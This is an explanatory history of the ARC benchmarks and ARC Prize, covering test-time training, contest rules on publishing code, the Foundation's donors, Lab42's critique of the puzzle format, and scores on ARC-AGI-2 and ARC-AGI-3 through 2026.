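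Cole and Osman explained the idea publicly, with Lab42's help, well before their 2025 paper. *Awesome ARC* links to their article on Lab42's site from late 2023 and to a Lab42 interview with Cole from early 2024. Barbadillo worked from interviews with the team, which contained "little information but enough to make educated guesses". Adding test-time training increased the number of tasks one of Barbadillo's models solved from 11 to 33.

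Barbadillo then added icecuber's program, which had won the first competition in 2020. The competition had changed hosts twice since then. The program needed only an ordinary processor, so it could run in the background while the neural network used the graphics chip, and each supplied one of the two permitted guesses. The combination scored 40 percent, with some of the points coming from icecuber's program.

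The ARChitects and both of the top prize-winning papers also used test-time training. Cole and Osman describe the work of Akyürek and colleagues, in one of the papers, as a replication of their own approach. The other paper, by Li and colleagues, used test-time training for the half of their system that predicts the output grid directly. *ARC-AGI-3* dates the first strong results from deep learning to ARC Prize 2024, which overlooks MindsAI's share of first place in the last ARCathon. Many other teams took up test-time training in 2024.

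It remained the leading approach the following year on the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the winning team, NVARC, built on the ARChitects' published entry, and MindsAI came third.

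## What changed with control: rules, the next benchmark and Lab42's criticism

### Paying only for published code

Only teams that published their code could win a prize in ARC Prize 2024. MindsAI kept its code secret and so gave up the $25,000 for first place, which went to the ARChitects, who scored two points lower.

Lab42 had wanted promising ARCathon algorithms to become open source, but it seems not to have made this a condition of payment. Knoop and Chollet paid prizes only to entrants who open-sourced their work. MindsAI refused to do so, but other researchers lost little in the end because anyone could read the ARChitects' program, which also used test-time training.

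The organisers knew that such prizes would not persuade well-funded companies to share their work, and they promised in *ARC Prize 2024* to redesign the 2025 contest to account for this.

In 2024, a team could see its score on the private tasks before deciding whether to publish. From 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, each program ran on 240 unseen tasks. The leaderboard showed the score on 120 of them. The score on the other 120, which decided the prizes, stayed hidden until the entrants had published their code. Teams also couldn't tune their programs to these final tasks, because they got no feedback on them. The competition page for *ARC Prize 2025* called competing officially a "privilege" that came with a commitment to openness.

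The organisers may have been too pessimistic about companies. Nvidia's team, NVARC, won in 2025. Tufa Labs, one of the funded startups the organisers had in mind in 2024, won one of the two contests in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all of that year's winning solutions are open source.

### The leaderboard for commercial models

ARC-AGI-Pub, the second leaderboard, opened in the summer of 2024 for entries that called commercial models over the internet. ARC Prize covered the fees for checking a high score.

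Ryan Greenblatt used this freedom in his entry. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had the model repair the failed programs that looked most promising. His entry scored 43 percent on the semi-private set, compared with 5 percent for GPT-4o when asked directly for the answer. Jeremy Berman led the leaderboard with 53.6 percent.

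That was slightly below MindsAI's 55.5 on Kaggle, despite a far larger computing allowance. The organisers took this as a sign that better algorithms mattered more than computing power. That conclusion was hasty because a leaderboard without prizes probably attracted less effort, and o3 scored much higher a few weeks later with an enormous computing budget.

ARC-AGI-Pub's successor is the Verified Leaderboard, where the Foundation publishes the scores of models it has tested itself. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize normally requires a commercial model's provider to earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with that many customers has less reason to tune its model to one benchmark. A run may cost at most $10,000. ARC Prize at first estimated the cost of the o3 run at $346,000, about 35 times that limit.

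Lab42 never had to manage this kind of testing, because ARCathon programs ran offline. The Foundation requires the companies it tests to keep no data from the semi-private tasks, and concedes that some tasks may leak anyway. It also guards against leaks by releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

### The Foundation and its donors

Knoop and Chollet announced the ARC Prize Foundation in January 2025. Kamradt became its president and joined them on the board. The Foundation now dates its founding to April 2024, and a non-profit called ARC Prize Inc. was already behind the first contest, so it was probably an existing organisation with a new leader and a wider role. The April date also helps date the handover from Lab42, which was still publicising ARCathon at the end of February. Chollet must have committed himself to the new competition around then or within the next two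 months.

After 2024 the founders were no longer the only funders. Individual donors, including the economist Tyler Cowen, came first. On 4 November 2025 ARC Prize (2025) announced its first outside donations from AI laboratories. The five donors were presumably those shown on ARC Prize's home page around then: xAI, Google, Prime Intellect, Nous and Ndea. Ndea is Chollet and Knoop's own AI company, so it is hardly an outside donor.

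Ndea, the founders' company, is also the largest known donor. ARC Prize's profile on the AI Engineer conference website listed $2 million from Ndea and $1 million from xAI as of August 2026. The other gifts with published amounts, listed in ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, total about $714,000, including $100,000 from Google. By these figures, Ndea supplied more than half of the donations.

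The Foundation's policy gives sponsors no early access to hidden tasks and no special influence over its benchmarks. It has a panel of outside academics to review its methods, though not each result, and board members must stay out of decisions about any laboratory in which they have an interest. But in March 2026 its donation page offered "select donors" a place in advisory groups contributing to "next-gen benchmark criteria", and offered significant donors a possible seat on the board. These offers are hard to reconcile with the policy. There is no sign that a donor has distorted a score, but the Foundation should not be selling influence over a test used to evaluate its donors' models.

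### From ARC 2 to ARC-AGI-2

Control of the benchmark includes the power to decide what replaces it. Chollet and Lab42 had already started on a replacement before ARC Prize existed. On its ARC 2 page, Lab42 explained that the original tasks were less varied than they should have been. Some types, such as filling in the missing patch of a pattern, appeared more than once, sometimes in both the public and hidden sets. Anyone could draw a task for ARC 2 in ARCreate, Lab42's online editor, and submit it, but no type of task was to appear twice.

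| | ARC 2, as planned | ARC-AGI-2, as released in March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosts | Chollet and Lab42 | ARC Prize Foundation |
| New tasks from | the public | Foundation staff and partners |
| Target score | over 90% | 85% |
| Contest | yearly until a program reaches the target | yearly on Kaggle, last held in 2026 |
| Reward | prize money, engraved names, a trip to Davos | $1 million in prize money, $700,000 of it for reaching the target |

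ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but made the task rules more elaborate. In one task, small rectangles with holes serve as a colour key, so a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes. The solver must first notice that the rectangles stand for something.

The biggest improvement was testing on people, which the original benchmark had largely lacked. Between November 2024 and May 2025, the Foundation paid 407 members of the public to try candidate tasks in supervised 90-minute sessions. They solved 62 percent of the test grids they attempted. A task advanced only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two tries. The Foundation then balanced the public and hidden sets for difficulty. A crowdsourced collection would have needed the same checks, and Lab42 doesn't mention any on its page.

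Chollet and colleagues date the start of work on ARC-AGI-2 to late 2021, before Lab42 opened, so ARC 2 and ARC-AGI-2 were probably one project that changed hosts. ARC-AGI-2 also kept the aim of avoiding repeated types of task. Reviewers compared the candidate tasks side by side and treated two as duplicates if a single program would probably solve both.

It is not known whether any ARCreate tasks were used in ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues write that its tasks were either new ones by Foundation staff and partners or "previously unused reserves" from earlier versions. Those reserves could include submissions from the public, which is more plausible because the Foundation thanked Lab42's staff in 2024 for their help with ARC-AGI-2. But the paper doesn't mention ARCreate, and its acknowledgments thank members of Ndea for candidate tasks and leave out Lab42. If tasks drawn in Lab42's editor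 were used, nobody has publicly credited the people who made them.

### Lab42's case against the format

In January 2025, a month after ARC Prize had thanked them for their help, Pfister and Jud published a paper arguing that Chollet's format could not measure progress towards general intelligence. They wrote it in response to o3's result. They accept Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire new ones, but argue that a program can do well on ARC without much ability to acquire new skills.

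Pfister and Jud first argue that every puzzle's rule combines a few basic operations, such as moving, counting or recolouring. Hodel's programming language shows that a programmer can write these operations down as a short list. The solver therefore only has to find the right combination. It never has to work out what kind of problem it is facing, which Pfister and Jud consider the harder part of most real problems.

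The examples also let a solver test its guesses before it answers. It keeps a candidate rule if the rule turns every example input into the right output, and otherwise tries another. Pfister and Jud conclude that trying enormous numbers of combinations can take the place of intelligence. With a library of 100 operations, for instance, there are 100 million sequences of four. The organisers had similarly estimated in *ARC Prize 2024* that a method like Greenblatt's could reach 85 percent by trying about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of millions of dollars.

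Most problems outside ARC don't allow this. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try a thousand ways of taking a bend. A robot can practise in a simulation, but only if somebody already knows the situation well enough to simulate it.

The weak point in Pfister and Jud's argument is that they write as if a rule that fits all the examples must be the right one. In the toy task from the first section, where one coloured cell fills the whole grid, the rule "take the higher number in the left column and paint everything that colour" gives the right output for all three examples. It fails on the test grid, 0 0 / 0 8, because the left column is empty and the rule leaves the grid blank. Checking eliminates bad rules, but the solver still has to choose sensibly among those that remain, and that choice is part of what Chollet wanted to test.

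Pfister and Jud's other complaints are sound. ARC limits the computing power a program uses during the test but not how much is used to train it beforehand. They also objected to the repeated use of the hidden tasks, which they thought new tasks and a ban on probing would fix. The 2025 contest partly addressed this by hiding the final scores.

### Many unknown worlds

Pfister and Jud thought the main fault lay in the format, so they proposed a different test. A program would enter perhaps ten simulated worlds, knowing nothing about them in advance, and receive a goal in each. It might control a robot that has to build housing on Mars, or an alien body on a gas planet in a universe with four dimensions. In another, it could only watch and would have to predict what happens next. It would never face the same world twice, and its score would depend on how fully and efficiently it reached its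 goals.

Pfister and Jud disagree with Chollet about how much a test may assume. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a useful intelligence test has to assume something about the problems. Chollet assumes the basic knowledge that people share, such as that objects persist, and argues that intelligence should be measured against human abilities. Pfister and Jud want to assume only that each world has some regularities, because human ideas about space or cause might mislead a program in other worlds.

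The practical advantage of Chollet's choice is that when a program fails an ARC task, the organisers can point to people who solved it. If every program failed on the four-dimensional gas planet, it would be hard to tell whether the programs lacked intelligence or the task was impossible. Pfister and Jud left the details of their benchmark open and didn't build it.

Chollet had already conceded part of their case. He called o3's result a "genuine breakthrough" but wrote that ARC was "not an acid test for AGI" and described it as a research tool. He and his colleagues also accept that nearly half of the original private tasks were open to brute-force search. But they thought better tasks would fix this, and they kept the grids because researchers knew them and had software for them. Early results supported their approach. The released version of o3, at its medium setting, scored 53 percent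 on the old tasks and 3 percent on the new ones.

This advantage didn't last. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successes, millions of times. Little in the hidden tasks would then be new to the model. The Foundation believes something like this had happened, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour names for ARC's numbers in its reasoning, though nobody had told it the colour code or mentioned ARC. Pfister and Jud had been right that checkable answers were a weakness, although they had worried more about searching during the test than about training before it.

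### ARC-AGI-3 and the latest scores

The Foundation replaced fixed puzzles with games in its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. The benchmark has 135 small games, 110 of them hidden, played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning.

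The Foundation scores each level by efficiency, dividing the number of actions a typical successful player took by the number the program took and squaring the result. If the player needed 10 actions, a program that needed 20 gets 25 percent for that level and one that needed 100 gets 1 percent, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing.

This resembles what Lab42's researchers had asked for fourteen months earlier: unfamiliar worlds, a need to explore, and a score for efficiency. But *ARC-AGI-3* doesn't cite them, and the resemblance doesn't prove influence. The games also remain consistent with Chollet's side of the argument. They use only basic human knowledge, and at least two of the ten people who tried each game had to solve it fully. One studio made all the games in one format, so they are far less varied than worlds like Mars and a four-dimensional gas planet.

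Pfister and Jud's remark about simulation has held up less well. Only actions in the game count towards the score, so a program can compute for any length of time between moves without penalty. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had commercial models write each game's rules as a program, correct it to match what happened in play and use it to plan their moves. The models built these simulations without being given a description of the games. The 99 percent score is for the public games, though, and the Foundation does not accept results on those as a measure of general ability.

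On the semi-private games, the best commercial model scored about 0.5 percent in March 2026 and 7.78 percent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent in November with a set-up that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3 percent, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The Foundation had planned at launch to give models no such help on its official leaderboard. It now reports both set-ups separately, and its decisions about testing conditions can evidently change a score by about 30 points.

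The open contests have advanced nearly as fast. The best score on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks was 24 percent in 2025. In the 4 December 2026 results, four teams passed 85 percent. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 percent, which was also high enough to meet Lab42's old target. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent.

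*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system from the same contests whose software agents write programs for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, test them and revise the answers. The system scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. It uses the guess-and-check method that Pfister and Jud said the format invited. But it ran offline on four graphics processors within twelve hours, so it could not have relied on the sort of spending they criticised in o3, and its guesses must have been good.

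### Lab42 after 2024

Pfister and Jud's paper is Lab42's latest known work on ARC. They signed it as members of the "Lab42 AI Research Institute" in Davos, so the laboratory still existed in some form in January 2025. It is unclear whether it is still active.

Lab42 almost certainly no longer has a formal role in ARC Prize. None of the eight people on ARC Prize's team page is among the four from Lab42 whom ARC Prize thanked in 2024. Lab42 isn't on the March 2026 list of donors or in the acknowledgments for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's history mentions it only for 2022 and 2023. Former staff may still help informally, but the ARC Prize Foundation now chooses the tasks, sets the rules and raises the money without Lab42.
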